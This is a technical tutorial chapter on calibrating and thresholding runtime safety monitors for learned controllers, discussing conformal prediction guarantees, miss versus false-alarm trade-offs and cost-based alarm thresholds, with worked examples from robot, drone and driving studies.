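Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, groups cases by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency. A well-calibrated monitor may still not be useful. The linear model in the two-report example always predicts 50%, and half of the approaches are hazardous, so its calibration error is zero even though it cannot distinguish hazardous approaches from safe ones.

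### Predicting safety from images

Mao and colleagues (2024) tested such predictors on a simulated racing car, which counts as safe while it is on the track, and on the cart that balances a pole. Each system had three neural network controllers that steered it from images. The researchers compared monolithic predictors, which go directly from recent images to a safety label, with composite ones, which forecast a future image and pass it to a separate evaluator.

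Composite predictors deteriorated faster than monolithic ones at long horizons, although the researchers had expected them to do better there because they learn how the system moves. The researchers had also expected training for one particular controller to give better predictions, but monolithic predictors trained on a mixture of controllers had about the same accuracy and slightly fewer misses. This suggests that one monitor could serve several controllers.

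The composite predictors had only one advantage, a lower miss rate on the racing car, and the paper suggests that this may be desirable for safety. The tables in the extended online version, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), make this advantage look doubtful. They give the miss rate and the F1 score, which combines the share of "safe" predictions that are correct with the share of safe cases that the predictor recognises. Because half of the test cases were unsafe, these two figures imply a false-alarm rate. The values below are for predictions 200 steps ahead, and the last column is a rough calculation from averages over several controllers:

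| Racing-car predictor | F1 score | Miss rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monolithic | 72% | 38% | 22% |
| Composite, one evaluator | 36% | 18% | 74% |
| Composite, other evaluator | 60% | 88% | 19% |

One composite predictor had a low miss rate because it raised alarms most of the time. With the other evaluator, the same forecasts led to missed hazards instead of false alarms.

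For the monolithic predictor at 200 steps, calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.25 to 0.02 but improved the Brier score only from 0.27 to 0.19. A predictor that always reports 50% would score 0.25 on balanced data. The study concludes that predicting a probability is more suitable than predicting a label when the future is very uncertain. This is reasonable, but the calibrated probabilities here contained little information about which cases were hazardous. The composite results are also hard to interpret, because one predictor has a calibration error of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.43, although perfectly calibrated probabilities cannot score above 0.25.

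The 2025 study by Mao and colleagues reverses the main finding and reports that composite predictors are better, but its results are mixed. It uses newer network designs and adds a third system, a small physical car. At the longest horizon, the best composite predictor had a higher F1 score than the best monolithic one on the racing car (79% against 75%), and the two tied on the other systems. The other three composite predictors scored below all four monolithic ones on the racing car, but they had lower miss rates (34% to 36%, against 43% to 54% for monolithic predictors). The false-alarm rates cannot be calculated from these figures, because the study describes balancing only the training data.

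It also identifies distortion in the forecast images as one source of the misses. An evaluator that missed 0.4% of unsafe cases on normal racing images missed 53% on a set of strongly distorted ones. Misses on the distorted set fell to 7% when the evaluator was adjusted during operation to give confident, consistent answers for altered copies of the same image. On the cart pole, the same adjustment reduced misses only from 22% to 17%.

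### Failure predictors for robot policies

Recent detectors for robot policies often use the policy's internal activations instead of its camera images. Ahmed and colleagues break these activations into features they can link to events such as "gripper closing next". They then fit a logistic model, which computes a linear score from how often each feature is active and how often it switches on and off. The monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for several frames. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold on the same successful runs they used to fit the score, which tends to make false alarms look rarer than they will be in new runs.

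Two monitors can rank runs almost equally well and still differ in how often they raise false alarms. In simulations with the robot policy π0.5, the probability of scoring a failed run above a successful one was 0.991 for a monitor that used named features and 0.988 for one that used the full activations, but the second raised twice as many false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) relies mainly on ranking measures, which do not depend on a threshold. It combines two signals, one based on whether successive planned movements agree and the other on how unusual the internal activations are. The first was more accurate, and the second gave earlier warnings. Such results help designers choose a score, but an operator also needs the false-alarm and missed-hazard rates at a specific threshold.

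How designers combine scores affects both false alarms and missed hazards. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if the observations are unusual and the policy's actions are also erratic. This caught 91% of failures with far fewer false alarms than an alarm on either sign alone. They still recommend the more sensitive rule where a failure could endanger people. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also warns that raising an alarm whenever any one of several detectors is triggered may increase false alarms.

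According to *FailBench* (2026), a collection of 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen sources, most recent detectors set their threshold from successful runs alone. This avoids the need to collect failures, but successful runs can only show how often a monitor raises false alarms. Estimating its miss rate also requires failed runs, which should resemble the failures that will occur in operation. Researchers often construct failures deliberately, and *FailBench* cautions that a detector can then score well by recognising traces of how the failures were constructed.

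## Conformal calibration: which error it bounds and under what conditions

A detector that scores failed runs higher than successful ones still needs an alarm threshold, and a threshold that suited the training runs may miss far more hazards on new runs. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using held-out examples, called the calibration set, to keep a chosen error rate within a limit on average.

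The bound holds if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that every ordering of all the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this condition. The cases engineers choose for the calibration set determine which error rate the bound applies to.

### Setting the threshold by rank

Suppose that engineers want the monitor to miss at most 5% of hazardous approaches, and that higher scores mean more danger.

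1. They choose the target $\varepsilon$, here 0.05.
2. They collect $M$ hazardous approaches that played no part in training, and compute one score for each, for example the score at the last step from which a go-around would still succeed.
3. They calculate $k = \lfloor \varepsilon (M+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. They use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a new score is at or above it. If $k = 0$, the monitor has to raise an alarm every time.

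Now a new hazardous approach begins. If it is exchangeable with the $M$ old ones and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the joint ranking. The monitor misses the hazard only if the new score takes one of the $k$ lowest places, so

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{M+1} \leq \varepsilon.$$

Ties can only lower this probability, because a score equal to the threshold also triggers an alarm.

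With 19 hazardous examples and a 5% target for missed hazards, $k = 0.05 \times 20 = 1$, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. A new hazard scores below all of them, and is missed, with probability 1/20. With 10 examples, $0.05 \times 11 = 0.55$ rounds down to $k = 0$. A threshold at the lowest of the ten scores would miss a new hazard with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so the monitor can meet the 5% target only by always raising an alarm. In general, the same happens with $M$ examples whenever the target is below $1/(M+1)$.

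This way of limiting misses goes back to a 2021 preprint by Luo and colleagues. Earlier conformal detectors were designed to limit false alarms instead. Luo and colleagues round in the other direction, so their bound, $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$, is looser. Under it, 19 examples would be just too few for a 5% target, but by the rank argument, 19 are enough.

They also prove that, with $M$ calibration examples and a target of $\varepsilon$, any rule that depends only on the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least $1 - (M+1)\varepsilon$. With 10 examples and a 5% target, this minimum is 45%, and a monitor could reach it only by raising some of its alarms at random.

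### Three kinds of guarantee

Calibrating on hazardous cases limits the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the score of a robot-grasping monitor with random numbers. The monitor still met its miss-rate limit but raised alarms on 90% to 95% of the grasps that would have succeeded.

The miss limit is calculated only from hazardous cases, so it still holds when the base rate of hazards changes. An operator can multiply the limit by the base rate to find the maximum rate at which hazards will occur without an alarm. If 1% of approaches are hazardous and the monitor misses at most 5% of those, a hazard will occur without an alarm in at most one approach in 2,000.

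Calibrating on safe cases bounds the false alarm rate in the same way. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is above the highest of 19 safe scores, a new safe case triggers an alarm with probability at most 1/20. This doesn't limit misses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies the bound.

Ordinary conformal prediction calibrates on safe and hazardous cases together. For each new case it outputs a set of labels, which may contain "safe", "hazardous" or both, and the set includes the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This guarantee, called label coverage, does not limit either the false-alarm rate or the missed-hazard rate to $\varepsilon$. For example, if 400 of 10,000 approaches are hazardous, a monitor that always outputs "safe" has 96% coverage but misses all 400 hazards.

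False alarms can be just as frequent. A set with both labels always includes the true one, so a monitor that outputs both labels every time has 100% coverage. If the operator treats every set that includes "hazardous" as an alarm, this monitor raises an alarm on every safe approach. Under the same rule, every miss is a coverage failure, so with coverage of at least $1-\varepsilon$ and a hazard base rate of $b$, the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon/b$. If 1% of approaches are hazardous, using this bound to limit the miss rate to 5% would require 99.95% coverage.

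| Calibration cases | What stays within the limit | A useless monitor that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Miss rate | Raises an alarm every time |
| Safe | False-alarm rate | Never raises an alarm |
| Both together | Share of label sets without the true label | Outputs "safe" every time, if hazards are rare enough |

Designers can also calibrate separately on hazardous and safe cases. The hazardous cases give the highest threshold that meets the miss target, and the safe cases give the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm target. If the safe-case threshold is higher than the hazardous-case threshold, no threshold meets both targets, and the designers need a better score or looser targets.

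### How the size of the calibration set affects the true miss rate

The 5% limit applies to the miss rate averaged over random draws of both the new case and the calibration set. An operator who installs one monitor has only one calibration set, so that monitor's true miss rate may be well above or below 5%.

The spread is easy to calculate when the cases are independent. With 19 examples, the threshold is the lowest calibration score. The true miss rate exceeds some value $x$ exactly when none of the 19 examples comes from the lowest-scoring share $x$ of all hazards. The probability of this is

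$$\Pr(\text{true miss rate} > x) = (1-x)^{19}.$$

At $x = 0.05$ the formula gives 38%, so more than a third of such monitors miss more than 5% of hazards. Setting the formula equal to 1/20 gives $x = 1 - 0.05^{1/19} \approx 0.146$, so one calibration set in twenty produces a monitor that misses more than about 14.6% of hazards.

The spread narrows slowly as the set grows. All the rows below use a 5% target:

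| Hazardous examples | Alarm threshold | Miss rate exceeded by one set in 20 |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10 | None (permanent alarm) | 0% |
| 19 | Lowest score | 14.6% |
| 59 | Third-lowest score | 10.3% |
| 199 | Tenth-lowest score | 7.8% |

An operator may prefer a guarantee for the installed monitor, for example 95% confidence that its true miss rate is at most 5%. Luo and colleagues argue that such guarantees need far more data, because the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Their formula, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 600 hazardous examples for this target even if the monitor misses none of them.

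But Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small error rates. With 59 examples and the lowest score as the threshold, the exact probability that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. The stronger guarantee takes about three times as many examples as the guarantee on the average miss rate, rather than the thirty times given by Hoeffding's inequality. It also causes more false alarms, because the threshold is low enough to miss only 1.7% of hazards on average.

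### Testing the limit on misses

Luo and colleagues tested miss-rate calibration on two collections of recorded driving scenes, one with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and one with about 16,000. The score was the predicted distance to the nearest car, with cars in the direction of travel counted as closer. The calibration sets contained only about 50 to 70 hazardous cases. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound. On the smaller collection, the false alarm rate was usually well below 1%.

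The grasping monitor had a less informative score, so it raised more false alarms. With a 5% target, it missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Relaxing the target to 10% increased the misses to 10% and cut the false alarms to 4%.

Hazardous examples can be scarcer than this, and setting some aside for calibration leaves fewer for training the score. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* avoids having to set any aside. In its basic setting, a person watches recorded or simulated flights of a small drone and stops each one that looks unsafe. The score of a new state is its distance to the nearest stopped state minus its distance to the nearest safe one, so low values mean danger. To set the threshold, the researchers compute this score for every stopped state with that state itself left out, so that each is scored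 as if it were new. They prove that the limit on missed hazards still holds.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that had no information about four obstacles and collided in about half of its flights. The simulator stopped each flight at the collision. Each of 20 repetitions used 25 new collisions to build the monitor and 500 flights to test it. The method's average miss rate stayed within every target they tried. Two simpler scores, one based only on the distance to hazards and one based only on the distance to safe states, also met every target on average but raised more false alarms. The score based on safe states did poorly because a flight from a new starting point could be far from every recorded safe flight without being in danger.

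The researchers also compared their method with a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest. These classifiers needed 15 of the 25 collisions for training, which left 10 for calibration. At equal miss rates, the nearest-neighbour method raised fewer false alarms than all of them except a random forest that gave both classes equal weight, which did about as well. The split put the classifiers at a disadvantage, so the comparison does not show that nearest neighbours give a better score when hazards are plentiful. Using collisions for training also raises the lowest possible target miss rate, from 1/26 (3.8%) with 25 calibration examples to 1/11 (9.1%) with 10.

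A second test used camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed about to miss it. The limit held on average for every way of compressing the images. The simple statistical methods caused fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the same few flights or a large pretrained one. The monitor was trained to reproduce one person's judgement, so its miss rate is the share of flights that this person would have stopped and the monitor would not.

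### A limit on false alarms for robot policies

Robot failure detectors more often calibrate on successful runs. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, do this for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Their network learns from both successful and failed runs and gives a failure score at every step. The threshold comes from held-out successes only:

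1. Take 30% of the held-out successful runs, and compute the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $\sigma_t$ at each step $t$.
2. For each of the other runs, find the largest upward deviation, $D = \max_t (s_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$.
3. Choose $q$ so that only a share $\alpha$ of these runs have a deviation above it.
4. In operation, raise an alarm as soon as $s_t \geq \mu_t + q\sigma_t$.

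The threshold is higher at stages where successful runs normally vary a lot. Each run contributes one number, its largest deviation, so the limit $\alpha$ applies to whole runs and does not weaken as a run gets longer.

The main experiments used loose limits of 15%, 20% and 25%, and the results are averages over the three. Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate therefore add up to twice the difference between 100% and the balanced accuracy.

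In one simulated benchmark, balanced accuracy was 86% on tasks the detector had seen in training and 71% on new ones. On the new tasks, the miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 57 percentage points, so the detector either missed at least 37% of failures or exceeded its average false-alarm limit of 20%. It was still the best detector in that comparison. On new kitchen tasks with a real robot arm, balanced accuracy was 97%, so the miss rate was below 6%. The calibration procedure was the same in both cases, and an operator cannot tell from a false-alarm limit which of these miss rates to expect.

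Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately on new tasks, because the calibration runs come from familiar ones. They find that the scores of successful runs look similar on familiar and new tasks, which makes it plausible that the limit holds on new tasks but does not guarantee it.

### Neural predictive monitoring and rejected predictions

In neural predictive monitoring, a neural network predicts whether the system will reach an unsafe state within the horizon, and the guarantee is label coverage. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) extends this method to monitors that receive only noisy and incomplete measurements. The paper's end-to-end design predicts the label directly from the measurements, while its two-step design first reconstructs the system's states and then predicts the label from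 them. The paper tests both designs on six simulated systems: a pendulum on a cart, a nerve cell, a pair of oscillators, three water tanks, a network of enzyme reactions and a helicopter.

With a 95% target, label coverage was about 95% to 97%, but the example with 4% hazards shows that coverage alone does not limit misses. Cairoli and colleagues therefore add a rule that rejects doubtful predictions. For each label, they compute a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration cases that fit their true label worse than the new case fits the label being tested. A prediction is doubtful if the other label also has a high p-value or if neither label does. A second classifier learns from past mistakes how doubtful a prediction must be to be rejected.

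For five of the systems, these are the results of the two-step design on 10,000 test cases each:

| System | Accuracy | Rejected predictions | Misses caught by rejection | Misses not caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | 98.4% | 10.0% | 81 | 10 |
| Oscillators | 99.7% | 3.5% | 17 | 0 |
| Water tanks | 98.9% | 10.5% | 52 | 4 |
| Enzyme reactions | 99.2% | 6.1% | 52 | 0 |
| Helicopter | 99.8% | 4.0% | 8 | 0 |

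Rejection caught 210 of the 224 misses. The end-to-end design had more misses on these systems, 290, but left nine uncaught. It also rejected more predictions, an average of about 11% over all six systems compared with 9%.

Miss rates depend on both these counts and how many of the test cases were hazardous. The 91 misses on the pendulum would be a miss rate of 18% if 5% of the cases were hazardous, and less than 2% if half were. The rejection rule has no conformal guarantee, because an ordinary classifier decides what to reject.

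An operator has to decide how to treat a rejected prediction. Treating every rejection as an alarm would reduce the misses on the pendulum from 91 to 10. But only 144 of the roughly 1,000 rejected pendulum predictions were wrong, and each rejected prediction that was correctly "safe" would become a false alarm.

All six systems have deterministic dynamics, so the true state determines what happens next, and one simulation from each state is enough to label it. The only uncertainty comes from the measurements. The landing approach is not deterministic in this way, because the driver of the maintenance vehicle may stop or go from the same position. The later tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues also covers such systems. If several futures are possible but their probabilities are unknown, a state counts as safe only if every possible run from it is safe. If the dynamics are random, a state has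 a distribution of outcomes instead of a single label, and the monitor has to predict that distribution.

### How correlation in time breaks exchangeability

Successive steps of one run resemble each other more than they resemble steps from other runs. Suppose all 19 hazardous examples come from consecutive steps of one hazardous approach and have almost identical scores. The calibration set then effectively contains one approach instead of 19. A new hazardous approach is about as likely to score below the old one as above it, so the miss probability is close to 50% instead of 5%.

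Luo and colleagues avoid this by drawing only one trajectory at random from each driving scene. The limit then applies to each new case individually, even if the new cases are related, but misses can still cluster. They point out that clustering matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, and more to a company whose whole fleet could miss hazards at the same time.

They consider clusters of misses unlikely in practice because the miss rate varied little between random divisions of the data. The evidence for this is weak. For a 6% target, they report a variance of 0.0014, or a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. Each scene also contributed only one trajectory, so the experiment could not have detected misses that cluster within a scene.

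Cairoli and colleagues tested correlated data by cutting overlapping windows from longer runs. Label coverage stayed between 93.4% and 95.9%, close to the 95% target, although the theory no longer applied. The calibration windows came from 850 separate starting states, which probably helped. However, the predictions became less reliable, and the two-step design rejected 31% of the pendulum cases instead of 10%.

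### How a shift in conditions breaks exchangeability

The hazards in operation may also differ from those in the calibration set. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* measures the effect with the simulated drone, which hits different obstacles depending on which side of the room it starts on. The target was a 5% miss rate with 25 calibration collisions. When all 25 came from flights that started on one side, the miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started on the other. When a quarter or half of the collisions came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture of test flights. Calibration can therefore tolerate a change in how often each kind of failure occurs, provided that the calibration set includes every kind.

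The response to an alarm can also cause a shift. In another experiment, a constraint kept the drone out of the region where the monitor would raise an alarm, but collisions fell only from 52% to 32% of flights. Most of the remaining collisions happened near the corners of the obstacles, outside the alarm region, where the monitor cannot detect them.

When the researchers instead left the controller unchanged until an alarm and then switched to a backup that steers towards recorded safe flights, collisions fell to 14%. In this arrangement, the calibration stays valid until the first alarm. Tabbara and colleagues have the same problem with their conformal margin, so they recalibrate it on runs of the finished filter.

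Cairoli and colleagues improved their networks by retraining them with cases that the rejection rule had flagged, and put some of these cases into the calibration set. That set then contained more difficult cases than the test set, so the guarantee no longer applied, although coverage rose to between about 97% and 100%. Harder calibration cases tend to make a monitor more cautious, but it misses more hazards when the cases it meets in operation become harder.

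### Robust calibration

Robust conformal prediction assumes that conditions will change by no more than a chosen amount and makes the threshold stricter to compensate. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance $d$, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. For a fixed threshold, the probability of a miss can therefore rise by at most $d$, so the average miss rate in the new conditions is at most $\varepsilon + d$.

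To keep misses below 5% with $d = 2\%$, engineers would calibrate to 3%, which takes at least 33 hazardous examples instead of 19. If $d$ is 5% or more, this bound can guarantee a miss rate below 5% only if the alarm is always on. For example, if one hazard in five is of a kind missing from the calibration set, $d$ can be 20%, and a monitor calibrated to 5% can miss up to 25% of hazards.

Nobody can measure $d$ before the new conditions occur. A robust monitor relies on the assumption that change is limited, rather than that nothing changes, and a new kind of hazard may violate both assumptions.

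### Adaptive calibration and the long-run average

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold after each error, so it needs no assumption about the new conditions. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses it to monitor systems whose inputs no longer resemble the training data.

A cart-pole experiment shows why a monitor should not simply raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs. A small neural network was trained to balance a pole on a cart. The gravity and the pole's length and mass were then changed, and each setting was simulated 100 times for up to 20 steps. The system counted as safe while the pole leaned less than 12 degrees and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. In many settings, the controller kept the system safe even though the states became very unlike the training data,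 so an alarm on unfamiliar inputs would have been false.

Their monitor therefore predicts the robustness over the coming steps, which is negative for a violation, and places a region around the prediction. An operator can raise an alarm whenever the region includes negative values. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the region at step $t$ fails to include the true robustness and 0 otherwise. After each step, the method updates its error level:

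$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - e_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the long-run target and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustments. An error lowers $\varepsilon_t$ and widens the next region, and a correct region lets the next one shrink slightly.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows why the average error approaches the target:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

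The level $\varepsilon_t$ cannot drift far. Once it falls below zero, the region includes every possible value, so no error can occur and the level rises again. Above 1, the region is empty, so every step is an error and the level falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \varepsilon\right| \leq \frac{\max\{\varepsilon_1,\, 1-\varepsilon_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

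This bound holds for any sequence of conditions, but it may take a long time to become informative. With $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $96/T$. After 100 steps, the bound still allows any average error from 0 to 100%. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 9,600 steps, or two hours and 40 minutes at one reading per second. A larger $\gamma$ shortens this time but makes the regions change more abruptly.

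Adaptation alone also tends to make the monitor overcautious in unfamiliar conditions. Lin and colleagues counter this with incremental learning, in which the monitor keeps several predictors for different conditions and selects among them during operation. They tested the combination on a small car among fixed obstacles and a racing car among moving ones. They report that the adaptive method reached its coverage target where other methods did not, and that the full monitor detected most violations early with a smaller increase in false alarms. The monitor had error-free information about the system's state, the map and the obstacles, so the tests did not include the sensor errors that make the landing approach difficult.

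Meeting a long-run error target does not guarantee correct alarms in any single episode. Over 10,000 steps, a 5% error rate allows 500 errors. If a dangerous approach has 25 steps in which an alarm would help, the monitor can be wrong at all 25 and still meet its target. This is a realistic concern because predictors are often least accurate in rare situations, where hazards also tend to occur.

The adjustment also comes too late to help in the episode that made it necessary. With the values above, each error lowers $\varepsilon_t$ by 0.0095, so it takes six errors in a row to bring the level from 0.05 to below zero, where an alarm is certain. Each error also becomes known only after a delay, because the true robustness over the next 25 steps depends on all 25, and the violation may have happened by then. If an alarm leads to a go-around, the monitor gets no feedback, because the outcome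 of the abandoned landing stays unknown.

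## Choosing the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration converts a target error rate into a threshold, but someone still has to choose the target. The right choice depends on how much harm false alarms and missed hazards each do, and therefore on what happens after an alarm.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs

Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of an alarm in a safe case and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a hazard without an alarm. Assume for now that an alarm always averts the hazard and that a correct alarm costs nothing. If the risk is $R$, raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-R)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $R\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alarm is cheaper when

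$$R > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around, the alarm threshold is a 1% risk of a hazard. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million, and few monitors can distinguish a risk that small from zero.

The rule needs a calibrated risk estimate. A monitor that reports half the true risk stays silent until the true risk reaches 2%, where silence has an expected loss of 1.98 go-arounds and an alarm 0.98. A monitor that reports double the true risk starts raising alarms at a true risk of 0.5%, where an alarm has an expected loss of 0.995 and silence 0.495. The largest avoidable loss per decision is therefore 1 go-around for the monitor that understates the risk and 0.5 for the one that overstates it, which is a mild argument for erring toward overestimates.

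The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated estimate already reflects it. If hazards become rarer, engineers should recalibrate the estimate and keep the same threshold.

Real fallbacks sometimes fail, and they can cause accidents of their own. Let $K$ be the cost of any intervention, needed or not. Let $s$ be the probability that the fallback averts a real hazard, and $g$ the probability that it causes an equally costly accident in a safe case. Silence still costs $R\,C_{\text{miss}}$, but an alarm now costs $K + R(1-s)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-R)\,g\,C_{\text{miss}}$, so the monitor should raise one when

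$$R > \frac{K/C_{\text{miss}} + g}{s + g}.$$

With a perfect fallback and $C_{\text{miss}} = 99K$, the threshold is again about 1%. If the go-around averts only half of the collisions, the threshold doubles to 2%, because each alarm prevents fewer collisions on average. If the go-around also causes an accident in one of every 200 otherwise safe approaches, the threshold rises to 3%.

### When false alarms cost more than misses

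When a robot can simply repeat a task, not raising an alarm can cost less than raising one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the costs for simulated robot arms whose alarms stop the run, reset the scene and start a new attempt. A reset costs one unit, and a successful run of median length costs 0.1. A missed failure wastes only the time until the 220-step limit, since the scene needs a reset anyway.

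The monitor that measures how long the arm has barely moved detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133. Detecting a failure saved an average of 87 steps, or 0.09 units. A false alarm added about 1.24 units because it required a reset and a new attempt, which might also fail. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures.

If a share $p$ of runs fail, the monitor detects a share $d$ of them, each detection saves $S$ and each false alarm costs $F$, then acting on the alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate is below

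$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{F}.$$

When 13.7% of runs fail, the break-even false-alarm rate is 1.01%. The monitor's rate was 7.25%, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that acting on its alarms cost 0.08 units more per completed task than never intervening. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 3%. Under the cost rule, acting on an alarm around step 133 lowers the expected cost only if the probability of failure is at least about 93%.

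The researchers then chose thresholds directly to minimise cost, for eight combinations of monitor and response. In five of them, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test runs, and none of the eight clearly lowered cost compared with having no monitor. Monitoring lowered cost in some tests of deliberately weakened controllers. The largest reduction was 0.04 units per task, in a setting where 34% of runs failed.

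These thresholds would be far too high for a collision monitor. If each undetected failure also caused damage worth ten resets, and the alarm prevented that damage, the break-even false-alarm rate in the example would rise from 1% to about 50%.

### Rules that avoid putting a price on a hazard

If engineers can't agree on how much weight to give a collision, they can set the miss rate and accept the resulting number of false alarms. This suits cases where an operator or regulator has decided how many undetected hazards are tolerable and enough hazardous examples exist for calibration.

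Fixing the false-alarm rate makes sense when hazards are too rare to calibrate on, or when people will switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often. The miss rate then depends on how well the score separates hazardous situations from safe ones, so designers should still estimate the miss rate before relying on the monitor.

Either rule implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the earlier table of 1,000 approaches, extending the alarm from "crossing" to "mixed" reports catches 40 more hazards and adds 160 false alarms. An engineer who accepts this trade-off treats a miss as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. More generally, a threshold of $\lambda$ on a calibrated risk implies that a miss is $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ times as bad as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a threshold chosen for other reasons.

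A third option is to use separate thresholds for "safe" and "unsafe". Van der Maas and Junges call a trace safe if its risk is below $\lambda_s$ and unsafe if it is above $\lambda_u$. If the risk is between the two, the trace is inconclusive and neither verdict counts as an error. This is useful in evaluations where small errors in the estimated risk would otherwise determine whether a borderline alarm was right.

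In operation, a risk between the thresholds can trigger a milder response. Suppose a collision carries a loss of 99 units, and a go-around always prevents it but carries a loss of 1 whether or not it was needed. Radioing the vehicle's driver carries a loss of 0.1 and prevents half of the collisions. At a collision risk of $R$, the expected loss is $99R$ for continuing, $0.1 + 49.5R$ for the radio call and 1 for the go-around. Continuing has the lowest expected loss below a risk of about 0.2%, the radio call between 0.2% and 1.8%, and the go-around above that. Without the radio call, the go-around would start at about 1%.

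Designers sometimes pick the threshold that maximises a performance score, and the threshold can then depend heavily on which score they choose. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, tested this on recorded brain signals. A decoder guesses which of four robot commands a person has in mind, and a monitor blocks the command if the decoder's confidence is below the threshold. For all four decoders tested, maximising the F1 score gave a threshold of 0.9, while a "balanced" rule gave 0.1.

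A "safety-optimal" rule gave thresholds between 0.82 and 0.9, at which the monitor blocked 68% to 87% of commands. "Safety" here means overall accuracy, the share of commands that the monitor correctly blocked or correctly allowed, which was 57% to 70%. But the decoders were right only 27% to 46% of the time on test data. By those figures, blocking every command would have been correct in 54% to 73% of cases, and more accurate than the chosen threshold for three of the four decoders. When most commands are wrong, a monitor can score well on this measure by blocking all of them.

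### Why equal thresholds are not comparable

A setting of 0.05 can mean very different things. The table applies three of its meanings to the same 1,000 approaches, with a monitor that reports the true risk and enough data to ignore calibration error:

| What the designer sets to 0.05 | Reports that trigger an alarm | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Risk threshold | Mixed, crossing | 6% | 22% |
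| Limit on the miss rate | All | 0% | 100% |
| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Crossing | 40% | 3% |

Even the "staying clear" group contains 6% of the hazards, so the monitor can meet the limit on misses only by alarming all the time. A better sensor that split this group could let the monitor meet the limit with fewer alarms.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, a 5% setting means a wealth threshold of 20. This threshold limits false alarms when the certificate is valid but has no fixed relation to the risk of a violation, so the table has no row for it.

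Whether raising the threshold produces more or fewer alarms depends on the monitor. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents controlled by language models in driving and household tasks. Its threshold applies to the probability that the agent will stay safe, so raising it produces more alarms. In the driving scenarios, the monitor gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning at a threshold with no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds at stricter ones. Typical warnings may be much shorter.

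### Comparing monitors at matched error rates

To compare two designs fairly, evaluators can adjust each design's threshold until both have the same miss rate, then compare false-alarm rates. They can also match the false-alarm rates and compare miss rates. Plotting each design's detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies shows all these comparisons at once.

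Many studies reduce the curve to the area under it, which equals the probability that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random safe one. This can favour the wrong monitor if the curves cross. Suppose monitor A detects 70% of hazards at a false-alarm rate of 2% but improves only slowly after that. Monitor B needs a false-alarm rate of 20% to do well, but then detects 95%. With straight lines between these points and the corners of the plot, the miss rates are:

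| False-alarm rate | Miss rate of A | Miss rate of B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 30% | 91% |
| 10% | 28% | 53% |
| 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 50% | 15% | 3% |

B has a larger area under the curve than A (0.875 versus 0.84), but it catches more hazards only at false-alarm rates above about 16%, where the curves cross. An operator who can tolerate a rate of only 2% would miss three times as many hazards with B as with A.

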